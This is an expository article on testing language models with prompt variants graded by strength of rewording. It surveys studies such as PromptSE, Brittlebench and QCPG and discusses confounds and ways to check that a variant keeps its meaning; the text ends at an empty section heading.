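# Graded rewording of prompts: light, moderate and substantial variants in robustness tests of language models

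## What the three levels are and why a test would grade them

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to get a response. A model may handle one wording of a request well and another badly. Researchers call it prompt sensitivity, or brittleness, when a rewording that should not matter changes a model's results. To measure it, they write prompt variants, which are reworded versions of an original prompt that should ask for the same thing, and compare the results. In graded rewording, the tester writes variants at several set strengths, usually three, keeps the meaning fixed, and tracks how the results change as the wording moves away from the original.

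*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that books a flight when a user says "Book me a flight to NYC departing Friday morning" but behaves differently when the user rewords the request. Users should not have to find "magic words" to get their flight.

Wording also matters to anyone who reads benchmark scores, because a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) has usually given each task to every model in a single wording. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues collected about 5,000 paraphrased instructions and ran 20 models on 39 tasks. On a task about homophones, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models under one instruction and the worst under an equivalent one. The researchers also measured how well the rankings agreed across wordings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when every wording ranks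 the models in the same order and approaches 0 as agreement disappears. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, so which model looked better depended heavily on the wording.

Those models were from 2023, but newer models still have the problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open models and found that a single kind of change to the prompts altered the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases. Typos and spacing errors lowered scores more than paraphrase did. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. The corresponding drops for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

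Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt wordings and scored the replies both with the usual rigid methods and with a second language model as judge. On one science benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across wordings was 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 under the judge. This is a serious objection to the older results, including Mizrahi's, since part of that work relied on exact string matching. But individual answers still varied with wording even when average accuracy held steady. When human annotators marked a sample of the replies, all 12 wordings gave the same verdict on 73% of the questions, and at least one wording changed the result on the rest.

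### One request in three rewordings

A programming task is a convenient example because a tester can run the model's code and check whether it returns the right number.

| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a function that returns the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence in a list of integers. |
| Light (lexical) | Write a function that gives the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence in an array of integers. |
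| Moderate (stylistic) | I need a function for this. Given a list of integers, tell me how long its longest strictly increasing subsequence is. |
| Substantial | Take a list of integers. You may drop any elements but must keep the rest in order. Write a function that returns the most elements you can keep so that each is larger than the one before. |

A subsequence is what remains of a list after dropping elements without reordering the rest. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the correct answer is 3, because 1, 2, 5 is an increasing subsequence and no increasing subsequence is longer. A model should give that answer for all four wordings.

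The light variant changes three of the eighteen words. The moderate one turns a command into a personal request and splits the sentence in two, but it keeps the phrase "longest strictly increasing subsequence", the standard name of a textbook problem. The substantial variant drops the name and only describes the operation, so the reader has to work out what the problem is. A model that had only learned to produce a stock solution in response to the name would succeed on the original, light and moderate wordings but might fail on the substantial one.

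That makes the substantial variant the most informative and also the easiest to dispute. Two prompts have task equivalence when the same answers are correct for both and both require the same work from the solver. The substantial variant meets the first condition if the solver reads "the most elements" as a request for a number. Whether it meets the second depends on whether recognising an unnamed problem counts as extra work.

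### Where the grading came from

Testing at set strengths is older than language-model benchmarks, and its best-known form comes from computer vision. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) altered photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. It used several levels because the same kind of noise can be harmless or ruinous depending on how much of it there is, so a score at one setting is little guide to the effect of that kind of noise in general.

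For each corruption they added up a network's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that served as the yardstick:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The average of these ratios was 76.7 percent for the newer ResNet-50, against 100 percent for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error on clean images to measure how far it declined from its own starting point, the apparent gain in robustness disappeared. ResNet-50 was a better classifier to begin with but did not hold up better. Comparing language models only by their scores on reworded prompts risks the same confusion between initial accuracy and robustness.

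Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied levels to prompts in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first known as PromptBench. They generated 4,788 adversarial prompts, which are prompts altered to provoke errors, using attacks at the level of characters, words, sentences and meaning. These levels specify which part of the text changes but not how much of it, so swapping one word for a synonym and swapping ten both count as word-level attacks.

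*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an explicit numerical scale for the strength of rewording as part of PromptSE, its framework for models that write code. The scale sets the perturbation distance, which is how far a variant's wording is from the original, at 0.1 for light lexical changes, 0.2 for moderate changes of style or 0.3 for a substantial transformation that preserves the meaning. A language model writes the variants to these settings, in the voices of programmers with different moods and personalities. PromptSE then calculates elasticity, which is one minus the average absolute change in score between an original prompt and its variants, and combines elasticity over the three distances into a summary figure called AUC-E.

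PromptSE's numbered levels resemble the severity levels of the image benchmark ImageNet-C, but they are instructions to a writer rather than parameters of an algorithm. The instruction doesn't guarantee that a variant written at 0.3 is three times as far from the original as one written at 0.1, or even any further.

### What a scale adds to a pile of paraphrases

An ungraded set of paraphrases yields an average and a spread. With grades a tester can also look for the point at which a model starts to fail. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 grade-school mathematics problems at five levels of severity and defined a Collapse Point, the lowest level k at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the unaltered problems:

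CP = min{k : acc(L_k) < 0.80 × acc(L₀)}

GPT-4o-mini had a baseline accuracy of 0.893, so its collapse threshold was about 0.71. It fell below that at level 1 when Golsefid inserted irrelevant sentences, and at level 3 when the additions were on-topic padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a baseline of 0.943, never collapsed under either treatment. None of the four models in the study collapsed at any level of plain paraphrase. An ungraded test could not have established as much, because a null result on paraphrases of unknown strength might only mean that the changes were slight.

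Grading the variants also shows how accuracy changes as the rewording gets stronger. Suppose two models both solve 90% of the original problems and average 76% over the three kinds of variant. One scores 88% on light variants, 80% on moderate ones and 60% on substantial ones, while the other scores 76% at every level. Reporting only the average would hide this difference, and the two models need different remedies. The first handles small changes well but does much worse on large ones. The second loses as much accuracy when two words are swapped as when the whole problem is rewritten, which suggests that it depends on something specific to the original text, perhaps because that text was in its training data.

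Grades also let testers compare models, or whole studies, at the same strength of rewording. If one team rewords lightly and reports a loss of two points while another rewords freely and reports a loss of ten, the results don't show which model is more brittle. The matched paraphrase baseline follows the same reasoning. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies this control to experiments that alter one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's sex. Harmless rewordings that change about as much text as the edit under study show how much the results can be expected to change from rewording alone.

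### Three conditions

None of this works unless the variants keep the meaning, the levels really differ, and the changes in results exceed what chance produces.

Romanou and colleagues use a workable minimum standard, under which a change preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. It is easy to change the meaning by accident. Ma and colleagues open their paper with a tired developer who needs "to find the longest increasing subsequence" and a formal request for a function that computes its length, and they treat the two as functionally identical. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, a program that returns 1, 2, 5 does what the developer wanted but fails the formal request. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) includes a variant of a question about sore throats that omits the word "throat" and is now about the pain "of a sore".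 If a model does worse on such a prompt, the rewriter is at fault.

To check whether the levels differ, a tester can compare nominal distance, the level the rewriter was told to aim for, with measured distance, which the tester computes or rates on the finished text. Golsefid files every test under its measured level, so a variant requested at level 3 that turns out at level 2 counts as level 2. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) ranks whole rewording strategies by their average semantic distance from the original instruction, from about 0.07 for the gentlest to about 0.36 for the strongest. Without some such check, the levels can be out of order. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, the fourth of five levels is a free paraphrase, while the fifth adds a remark about the blue sky before the original question and repeats that question word for word. The fifth level ranks highest by kind of change,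 even though the wording of the question is the same. Ma and colleagues found a nearly flat curve when they averaged changes in pass rate over their models. Such a curve could mean that the models tolerated strong rewording or that the rewordings intended to be strong were actually weak.

The last condition concerns the noise floor, which is how much results change when the same prompt is run again. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which identical requests produced different outputs even under settings that should have made them deterministic. This matters more when there are fewer responses. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how unusual a model's inventions are, Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 on the baseline prompt about an alien creature and between 5.27 and 7.97 on five rewordings. Its score changed more than any other model's, and it gave only ten responses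 to each rewording, so some of that range may be due to chance.

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that require software tools. They repeated each task ten times at the most deterministic setting, then made four harmless changes to the prompts, such as collapsing spaces or adding a generic instruction. Average accuracy hardly changed between the altered versions, but the models passed and failed different tasks. Chen and colleagues report that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as rerunning.

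That ratio compares unlike quantities. The rerun figure describes the accuracy of whole runs, each an average over 150 tasks, while the rewording figure describes single outcomes, which vary far more than their average. The tables allow a fairer comparison by flip rate, the share of tasks on which the outcome changes between two runs or two wordings. For Llama 3.1 8B, a typical pair of wordings disagreed on about 2.7% of outcomes and a typical pair of reruns on about 0.1%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were roughly 3.5% and 1.2%. For Llama 3.3 70B, both were about 1%, so changing the prompt altered outcomes about as often as rerunning it.

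Few studies of rewording have taken this precaution. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and say they cannot separate the effect of wording from the randomness of a single run, so they treat their estimate of prompt-related variance as an upper bound. Some of the rank changes behind their 63% figure may have happened even with the wording unchanged.

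## Writing variants at each level

A graded test needs more variants than most people would want to write by hand, so testers usually have a language model write them. The simplest way to steer this rewriter is to describe in words how much it should change the prompt. Testers can also name a kind of linguistic change, or use a rewriter that takes numerical targets for meaning, vocabulary and grammar.

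### PromptSE's imaginary developers

Ma and colleagues built PromptSE's variants from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. Each prompt contains a function signature, which fixes the function's name and inputs, and a description of what the function should do. The generator rewrites the description in the voice of an imaginary developer.

To create a voice, PromptSE first picks one of eight emotions: focused, excited, confident, tired, calm, anxious, frustrated or stressed. Each emotion has a three-part template that describes the developer's state of mind, vocabulary and usual sentence form. The focused developer, for example, writes concise declarative sentences in precise technical terms.

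PromptSE then adds a personality profile, also in three parts:

- Technical orientation makes the developer an algorithm expert (who favours words like "complexity" and "optimal"), a pragmatic engineer ("build", "deploy"), an experimental innovator ("explore") or a defensive conservative ("ensure", "stable").
- Experience level separates juniors, who write concretely and ask for guidance, from senior architects, who write about structure and systems.
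- Collaboration style is logic-driven, collaboration-oriented, systematic or flexible.

These settings allow 32 profiles and, with the eight emotions, 256 voices.

PromptSE gives the rewriter the voice, the instruction for one of three levels, and a list of what must stay the same. It then checks the candidates' structure and interface, removes duplicates, and stores each remaining variant with its emotion, profile and level. With 30 variants per problem at each level, the full set for 164 problems has 14,760 variants.

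The strengths are only instructions to the rewriter, and Ma and colleagues report no measured distance for the finished variants. They list "edit magnitude" among the controls for their analysis of emotion but give no values for it, so readers can't tell how far apart the three levels ended up.

At the lowest level, 0.1, the rewriter's instructions can also conflict. The 0.1 instruction permits only light lexical changes, but an emotion template prescribes sentence forms as well as vocabulary. If the original is a dry technical description and the voice is a frustrated junior developer's, the rewriter can't fully follow both. If it favours the voice, the 0.1 variants will be much further from the original than the label suggests.

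The paper is inconsistent about what to freeze. In its description of the method, signatures, type annotations and imports stay unchanged, except that the rewriter may rename any parameter without a default value. In its description of the experiment, signatures stay exactly as they were. Renaming a parameter is harmless when the tests pass arguments by position, but it can make a correct program fail when they pass them by name. A tester who copies this method should freeze the parameter names too.

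PromptSE's main advantage is that its labels let testers trace every variant. If a model does badly on the 0.3 variants, the tester can look up which voices produced the failures. Real developers may not write like this, though, and Ma and colleagues concede that the templates simplify human expression.

### Four strengths for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses GPT-4o to rewrite each task, without emotion templates. The model follows a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) written for the required strength of rewording. The protocol also changes the sampling temperature. At higher temperatures, a model departs more often from its most probable next word, so its text is more varied.

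| Strength | Temperature | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | Synonyms, formality, active or passive voice, minor restructuring |
| Medium | 0.8 | Reordered information, restructured sentences, shifts of perspective, mixed styles |
| Strong | 0.9 | Conversational rewriting, implicit information, complete restructuring, personas |
| Naturalistic | 0.9 | Typos, abbreviations, irregular capitals, fragments, casual punctuation |

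Mild, medium and strong form a plausible scale. Naturalistic works better as a separate test of how agents handle the way people type, because a message can be full of typos and abbreviations and still keep the original words in the original order. The main experiments used only the naturalistic condition, with five variants per task, so the published prompt-robustness scores don't show how agents respond to increasingly strong rewording.

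The protocol requires every variant to keep the exact meaning, but the strong level also allows the rewriter to leave information implicit. In one published example, a traveller's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me---three total", which omits that the bags are checked.

Testing agents raises a further problem, because the first message is only part of the conversation. One of the two benchmarks in the study, τ-bench, simulates customer service, with a second language model playing the customer. If the tester rewords only the opening request, the simulated customer may return to its usual style in the next message. The protocol therefore adds a style directive to the simulated customer's instructions. At the strong level, the directive calls for contractions, occasional filler words such as "um" and "basically", and informal phrases, but still requires the customer to convey all the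 necessary information.

This makes the customer's style consistent, but the simulator writes new replies in each run, depending on what the agent has said, so nobody can check that part of the variant in advance. Longer conversations also contain more reworded text. A tester who uses style directives should save the transcripts and check them for lost information, and should also rerun the original condition with the same simulator to see how much its replies vary without a directive.

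The same study uses another graded scale, built in a way that would suit prompts as well. It alters data formats and field names to test whether agents cope with changes in their software environment. The mild setting only changes naming conventions, such as `flight_number` to `flightNumber`. The medium setting keeps those changes and adds new date, time and number formats, along with some restructuring. The severe setting keeps all of that and adds abbreviations and irrelevant material. Each level includes the changes from the one below, which guarantees their order.

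A tester could build prompt variants in sequence, making the moderate variant from the light one and the substantial variant from the moderate one, but any mistake in the light variant would carry over into the other two. A later rewrite could also undo an earlier one, for instance by changing "array" back to "list", so the tester would still have to compare each variant with the original.

### Choosing the kind of change

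"Moderate" can mean a more formal tone to one rewriter and a new sentence order to another. Naming the linguistic operation leaves less room for interpretation. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) uses 26 paraphrase types in six groups. Morphological types change a word's form or a modal verb, and lexical types change spelling, format or vocabulary. Syntactic types include switching between active and passive voice, leaving out words and rearranging clauses. Lexico-syntactic types change words and grammar together, as when "A sold it to B" becomes "B bought it from A". Discourse types change punctuation, switch between direct and indirect speech, or alter the structure of a passage. The last group covers other changes, such as additions, deletions and reordering.

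Wahle and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a collection of paraphrases labelled by type, then used it to rewrite the instructions for 120 tasks with each of the 26 types. They tested five models on the rewritten instructions. Unlike a general strength level, this design can show which type of change a model is sensitive to. On summarization tasks, for example, changes to morphology raised Command R+'s average score by 23.6% and lowered Llama 3 8B's by 16.4%.

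The list has two limitations for a graded test, though. First, some of its types aren't supposed to preserve meaning, such as "non-paraphrase" and "entailment", where one text merely follows from the other. Both belong to the last group, along with "identity", which should leave the prompt unchanged. Second, even an apparently harmless type can change the task. One "addition" turned a request for a headline into a request for a concise headline.

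The other limitation is that a type, like the attack levels in PromptRobust, describes the operation but not how much of the text it affects. A tester can turn a type into a scale by controlling the number of operations, for example by replacing two, four and eight words in prompts of similar length. Such a scale is easy to interpret because only the number of operations changes between levels. But it doesn't measure how the model handles a completely reworded request, so it can complement the three usual levels but not replace them.

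The type label also needs checking. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriter sometimes confused one type with another. In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B had to write a title for a review of cat food. Its title scored 0.33 for overlap with the reference title under the original instruction and 0 under the "identity" version. Either the rewriter had changed a text it should have left alone, or the model gave a different answer to the same text. Because the model's answers can vary in this way, it is worth including an identity variant that passes through the same pipeline as the others, to estimate the noise floor.

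### Rewriters with numerical controls

The numbers in PromptSE are labels for instructions. Bandel, Aharonov and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, trained a rewriter, QCPG, for which the numbers refer to measured properties of text. It takes a sentence and three targets:

- Similarity of meaning, which Bandel and colleagues measured with Bleurt, a model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning.
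- Syntactic distance, the number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, scaled for size. They used only the upper levels of the tree and removed the words.
- Lexical distance, the character edits needed to turn one sentence's words into the other's, regardless of word order.

The training data came from large collections of sentence pairs that people or software had marked as similar. For each pair, the model received the three measured values and the first sentence, and was trained to produce the second. It learned what a paraphrase with a lexical distance of 20 or 40 tends to look like. After training, the user supplies the values and the model writes a sentence to match them.

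A user can't simply request the same values for every sentence, because some sentences have much less room for change. Names and numbers are hard to replace without changing the meaning, so a sentence full of them has few distant paraphrases. Bandel and colleagues trained a second model to predict the typical values r(s) for paraphrases of a sentence s, and let the user choose an offset o from there. The target is then

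c(s) = r(s) + o

A graded test can set its levels at fixed lexical distances from the original prompt, or at offsets from the typical distance of that prompt's paraphrases. Suppose paraphrases of one question typically have a distance of 15, and those of another a distance of 30. An offset of 10 sets the targets at 25 and 40. The two rewrites should be about equally hard to produce, but the second will be further from its original. With fixed distances, some prompts will have no acceptable variant at the top level. Relative distances mean every prompt can have one, but a "substantial" variant will then be a different distance from the original for different prompts.

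When Bandel and colleagues raised the target for one property by up to two standard deviations, that property rose steadily in the output. The other properties also changed a little, since a switch from active to passive voice, for example, changes both grammar and words. When the target was raised further, the amount of syntactic and lexical change began to fall. A modern language model may not behave the same way when told to rewrite "very substantially", but this result is a good reason not to assume that a stronger instruction produces a text further from the original.

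With well-chosen settings, QCPG did better than the same kind of model without controls. On a set of user questions, average syntactic distance rose from 24.7 to 41.5 on a 100-point scale, lexical distance rose from 20.9 to 24.8, and the meaning score rose slightly, from 46.6 to 48.5. Human judges who compared the two systems on 50 of these questions gave 48% of their votes on meaning to QCPG and 36% to the uncontrolled model, with the rest tied.

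The meaning control depends, however, on how well Bleurt measures meaning. On the same kind of questions, the amount of rewording had a correlation of −0.36 with Bleurt scores and −0.19 with human judgments. A tester who requires a high Bleurt score will therefore tend to reject some variants that people would accept, and probably more of them at the substantial level.

QCPG was also trained on single sentences, including captions and questions, so it is a poor fit for a long prompt with code, examples and formatting rules. A tester can still borrow from its design by having a general language model write many candidates, then measuring them and keeping those within the chosen range. This takes more computation than writing to a target, but it doesn't depend on how the rewriting model interprets "moderate".

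### A working procedure

The first job is to list what must not change, before anyone writes a variant. The list depends on the task, but most prompts need at least these entries:

| Freeze | A change to avoid |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units and dates | "After 11 AM" becomes "late morning" |
| Names and identifiers | The rewriter renames a file, function or parameter |
| Conditions and limits | "Strictly increasing" becomes "increasing" |
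| Output format | "Return the length" becomes "find the subsequence" |
| Supplied material | The rewriter edits the text to translate or the code to repair |
| Amount of help | The variant adds a hint or gives away an intermediate result |

It helps to separate the instruction from the material it applies to. *E-Bench* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reworded and mistyped requests, does this and alters only the instruction. For example, if a prompt asks a model to convert a line of Python to Ruby, the tester rewords the request and leaves the Python unchanged. If text that must stay fixed appears within the instruction, the tester can replace it with a placeholder before rewriting and restore it afterwards. A simple program can check that each placeholder still appears the right number of times, but it can't detect a missing "not" in the surrounding words.

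Freezing a phrase such as "longest strictly increasing subsequence" prevents the rewriter from producing a substantial variant that describes the problem without naming it. A technical term should be frozen at every level when no exact description exists or when knowledge of the term is part of the task. Otherwise, the tester can freeze it only at the light and moderate levels.

Each level needs an instruction listing the changes the rewriter may make. At the light level, the rewriter might replace a few ordinary words but leave the grammar and order unchanged. At the moderate level, the rewriter could restructure sentences and change their formality, but keep the technical terms and the order of the requirements. At the substantial level, the rewriter could write new sentences in a new order and replace technical terms with exact descriptions. All three instructions should contain the same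 list of frozen items and the same rules about tone, spelling and added help.

The tester should request more candidates than the test needs, perhaps three times as many, because later checks will reject some. The substantial level will probably need the largest surplus, since meaning is harder to preserve as more of the wording changes. Duplicates that differ only in capitals and punctuation are easy to remove, but near-duplicates need a measure of word overlap and a cutoff. The tester should also compare each candidate with the original, which a rewriter sometimes returns unchanged, and with candidates at the other levels, because the same sentence can turn up as both a light and a moderate variant. The agent study's automatic filter removes candidates shorter than ten characters, which catches broken output but not duplicates.

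Finally, the tester should save the variants and give the same set to every model. If each model gets fresh rewordings, differences between models may come from the variants. The record for each variant should contain:

- the original prompt and the requested level
- the full instruction, including any emotion or persona
- the rewriter's exact name, version and date of use
- the temperature and random seed, where the provider allows the user to set them
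- the reason for rejection, if the tester rejected it

Even careful studies don't always make clear which model rewrote the prompts. Ma and colleagues name DeepSeek-Chat in one paragraph and DeepSeek-Coder in another, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess which one they used or ask them.

### What else changes with the level

If a model does worse on substantial variants than on light ones, the cause may be the greater distance from the original prompt or any other difference between the two sets.

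Length is the easiest of these to overlook. The four wordings of the subsequence problem given earlier, from the original to the substantial variant, have 18, 18, 21 and 37 words. A model that failed only on the last might have trouble with unnamed problems or simply with longer descriptions. One way to find out is to add a 37-word version that keeps the name:

> Write a function that returns the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence in a list of integers. The input is a list of integers, and the output is a single integer, the length of that subsequence.

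The second sentence only repeats what the first implies. If the model solves this version but fails on the substantial variant, length alone doesn't explain the failure.

In *E-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues sorted 600 requests by length, then rewrote the shortest third in colloquial language, paraphrased the middle third and summarized the longest third. Colloquial rewriting lengthened requests from an average of 15.7 words to 20.3, while summarizing shortened them from 47.2 to 32.3. The win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to a reference answer, fell by an average of 6.5 points for colloquial requests and 4.1 for summaries. The larger drop might come from the informal style, the extra words or the short length of the original requests. These explanations are hard to separate afterwards, but applying all three styles to the same requests would have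 ruled out the last one.

Wahle and colleagues found that, for Llama 3 70B, the correlation between a prompt's change in length and its score averaged 0.02 over 24 families of tasks. This is some evidence that longer rewordings aren't systematically better or worse. But the correlation could also be near zero if extra length helped on some prompts and hurt on others, and those effects matter in a study of prompt sensitivity.

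Emotion is a different kind of confound in PromptSE. Every variant has an emotional voice, and the study has no neutral variants at the same three strengths, so it can't separate the effect of rewording a request from the effect of adding emotion. Random selection should balance the emotions across levels on average, but the 30 variants of a single problem can cover only a small part of the 256 possible voices. A simple improvement would be to draw the voices once per problem and use the same ones at all three levels. That still wouldn't equalize the strength of the emotion, because a rewriter allowed to transform the whole text can express far more frustration than one allowed to change only a few words. Controlling for that difference would require neutral variants at each level.

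Typos should be graded on a separate scale from rewording. In *E-Bench*, paraphrasing lowered the average win rate from 81.9% to 77.1%, while automatic attacks on characters and words, applied about once every ten words, lowered it to 44.6%. The models were from 2023 and the attacks were harsher than ordinary mistyping, so the size of the drop can't be assumed to hold for current models. More recently, Romanou and colleagues also found that typos did more damage than paraphrasing. If typos appear only at the highest level of a test, they could cause most of a decline that the tester attributes to rewording. It is better to write variants without typos at every level first, and then add typos at the same rate to copies of all of them, including the original.

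The agent protocol raises the rewriter's temperature along with the strength of the rewording. Its strong variants may therefore differ more from one another than its mild ones do, and they may also contain more mistakes. Either could increase the spread of results at the strong level. Prompt Stability Scoring relies on the link between temperature and strength, using the rewriter's temperature to set how far variants depart from the original. When a written instruction sets the strength, it is cleaner to hold temperature constant, or to write a second set of mild variants at temperature 0.9 and see whether they behave differently. Users can't set the temperature of many reasoning models, so a procedure that depends on it won't transfer to them.

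The rewriter's own style may also affect the results. Heavier rewording puts more of the prompt in the rewriter's words, which may be especially familiar to models with related training. In PromptSE, a DeepSeek model wrote the variants, and the 14 tested models included three from DeepSeek and several Qwen models trained on DeepSeek outputs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rewriter may have biased their measurements. The direction of any bias is unclear, but a familiar style could hide some of the harm from stronger rewording. Having a second, unrelated model write some of the variants would show whether the result depends on the rewriter.

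Rejecting bad candidates can also make the levels less comparable. Prompts with many names, numbers and conditions will more often lack an acceptable substantial variant, and they may also be the harder tasks. If they drop out of the substantial level but remain in the light one, the model's average score at the substantial level will be too high. The tester should compare levels using only the prompts that have enough accepted variants at every level, and report how many prompts this excludes.

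## Checking that a variant still asks the same thing

A rewriter can change the meaning of a prompt even when strictly instructed not to, so the tester has to check the variants before running a model on them. Most automatic checks compare the meaning of two texts, but whether two prompts set the same task also depends on which answers are acceptable and how much work the solver has to do.

### Meaning, answers and work

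Two statements have the same truth conditions when no situation would make one true and the other false. Requests are neither true nor false, but by a similar standard, two requests mean the same when anything that fulfils one would also fulfil the other, whatever the circumstances. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the largest city in France?" don't meet this standard, because a country's capital need not be its largest city. The answer to both is Paris, so a tester who compared only the answers would treat them as the same question.

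A rewording can also keep the meaning but change the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes its correct label.

A variant can change how much work a question takes without changing the answer. To answer "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?", the solver has to identify the country and then recall its capital. A variant that mentions "the Eiffel Tower in Paris" has the same answer but gives it away in the question. This variant would meet Romanou and colleagues' minimum standard, which doesn't cover the amount of work.

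In the running example, deleting the word "strictly" changes the task. Many readers will then allow repeated numbers, which changes the right answer for the list 1, 2, 2, 3 from 3 to 4. Some people use "increasing" to mean "strictly increasing", so the shorter prompt is ambiguous. This ambiguity is just as bad for a test, because a model could reasonably answer 4 and be marked wrong.

Whether two wordings make the same request can also depend on context. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as two wordings of one request, which they are for most customers. But if a customer's subscription covers several plans, "end my plan" is ambiguous, and an agent that asks which one to end is being careful rather than brittle.

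Open-ended tasks are harder to judge because they have no correct answer to hold fixed. *AlienBench* uses five handwritten rewordings of its creature prompt, which avoid words that would narrow the category, such as "animal". But two of them widen it. The original asks for a "creature", while paraphrase A asks for an "organism" and paraphrase C for a "living being that evolved" on another planet. A plant or a microbe is an organism, but few people would call it a creature. "Evolved" also adds a claim about the creature's origins, which might lead a model to reason more about adaptation.

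The higher novelty scores under two of the paraphrases may mean that the models responded to a different request. Averaged over the ten models, novelty was 4.10 under the original wording and between 4.28 and 4.55 under the three rewordings that kept "creature". It was 5.50 under paraphrase C and 6.48 under paraphrase A, and all ten models scored higher on both than on the original. *AlienBench* gave 100 people the original prompt but not the rewordings, so it is unclear whether "organism" would also have made people more inventive.

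How closely a variant must match the original in the work it requires of the model depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know how well a coding model serves people who don't know the term "subsequence" can accept a variant that describes the problem without using the term. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of wording should keep the term or report variants without it separately.

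### Similarity scores

The cheapest automatic check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts. The program compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tester picks a threshold and rejects any variant that scores below it. This catches variants that have wandered off the topic, but it can miss a small word that reverses the meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score.

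Researchers faced this problem before they began testing chatbots. Morris and colleagues examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swapped words for supposed synonyms until a text classifier gave a different label. Both programs used similarity thresholds to preserve the meaning, yet in one film review a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated how well the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Morris and colleagues had proposed a minimum of 4, the point at which raters agree that the meaning is the same.

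These are average ratings, so they don't give the share of edits that failed. The study found that 38% of edits introduced grammatical errors, but Alkaeed and colleagues cite that figure as the share that lost their meaning.

A higher threshold helps, but the right value depends on the embedding model. Raters' answers in the Morris study supported a threshold of 0.98 for whole sentences, according to notes on the study's data listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) use a different embedding model and treat 0.80 as a common threshold for high similarity. They reworded the instructions for language models that judge other models' output. Their prompts had an average similarity of 0.93 and an average word overlap of 0.38 (the number of words two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either).

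A variant that seems to keep the original meaning in new words may still ask a different question. For example, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its variant asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult legal answer can be understandable without being easy, so a judge that says yes to the first question and no to the second may be reading both correctly.

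Subasic and colleagues also found that the similarity of two prompts barely predicted whether judges would give the same verdicts under both (r = −0.11). They take this as a sign that the judges respond to surface features. However, the similarities all lay between 0.92 and 0.95, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely. The embeddings may also have missed differences in meaning that affected the verdicts.

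### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Running the model in both directions helps catch omissions and additions. For example, a variant might change "strictly increasing list" to "increasing list". The original entails the variant, because every strictly increasing list is also increasing, but the variant doesn't entail the original. A check that ran only from the original to the variant would miss the deletion.

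Alkaeed and colleagues used this method on 200 medical exam questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, reordering clauses and translating between clinical and everyday language. Three inference models then compared every candidate p′ with its original p. A model approved the candidate if

e(p → p′) ≥ 0.85 and e(p′ → p) ≥ 0.85

where e is the probability of entailment, and if the probability of contradiction stayed below a limit in both directions. A candidate needed approval from two of the three models, and 1,776 of the 2,000 candidates got it.

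Entailment is a relation between statements, so the method suits a medical question, which mostly describes a patient, better than a command such as "Write a function". The method also depends on the inference model's knowledge. If the model has not learned what a subsequence is, it may reject the substantial variant of the running example, even though that variant matches the original.

An entailment check also misses rewording that does part of the solver's task. If a rewriter changes "short of breath when lying flat" to "orthopnoea", the two phrases entail each other, but the rewriter has recognised a clinical sign on the solver's behalf. Naming the textbook problem behind a programming task gives the same kind of help.

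### Language models as judges

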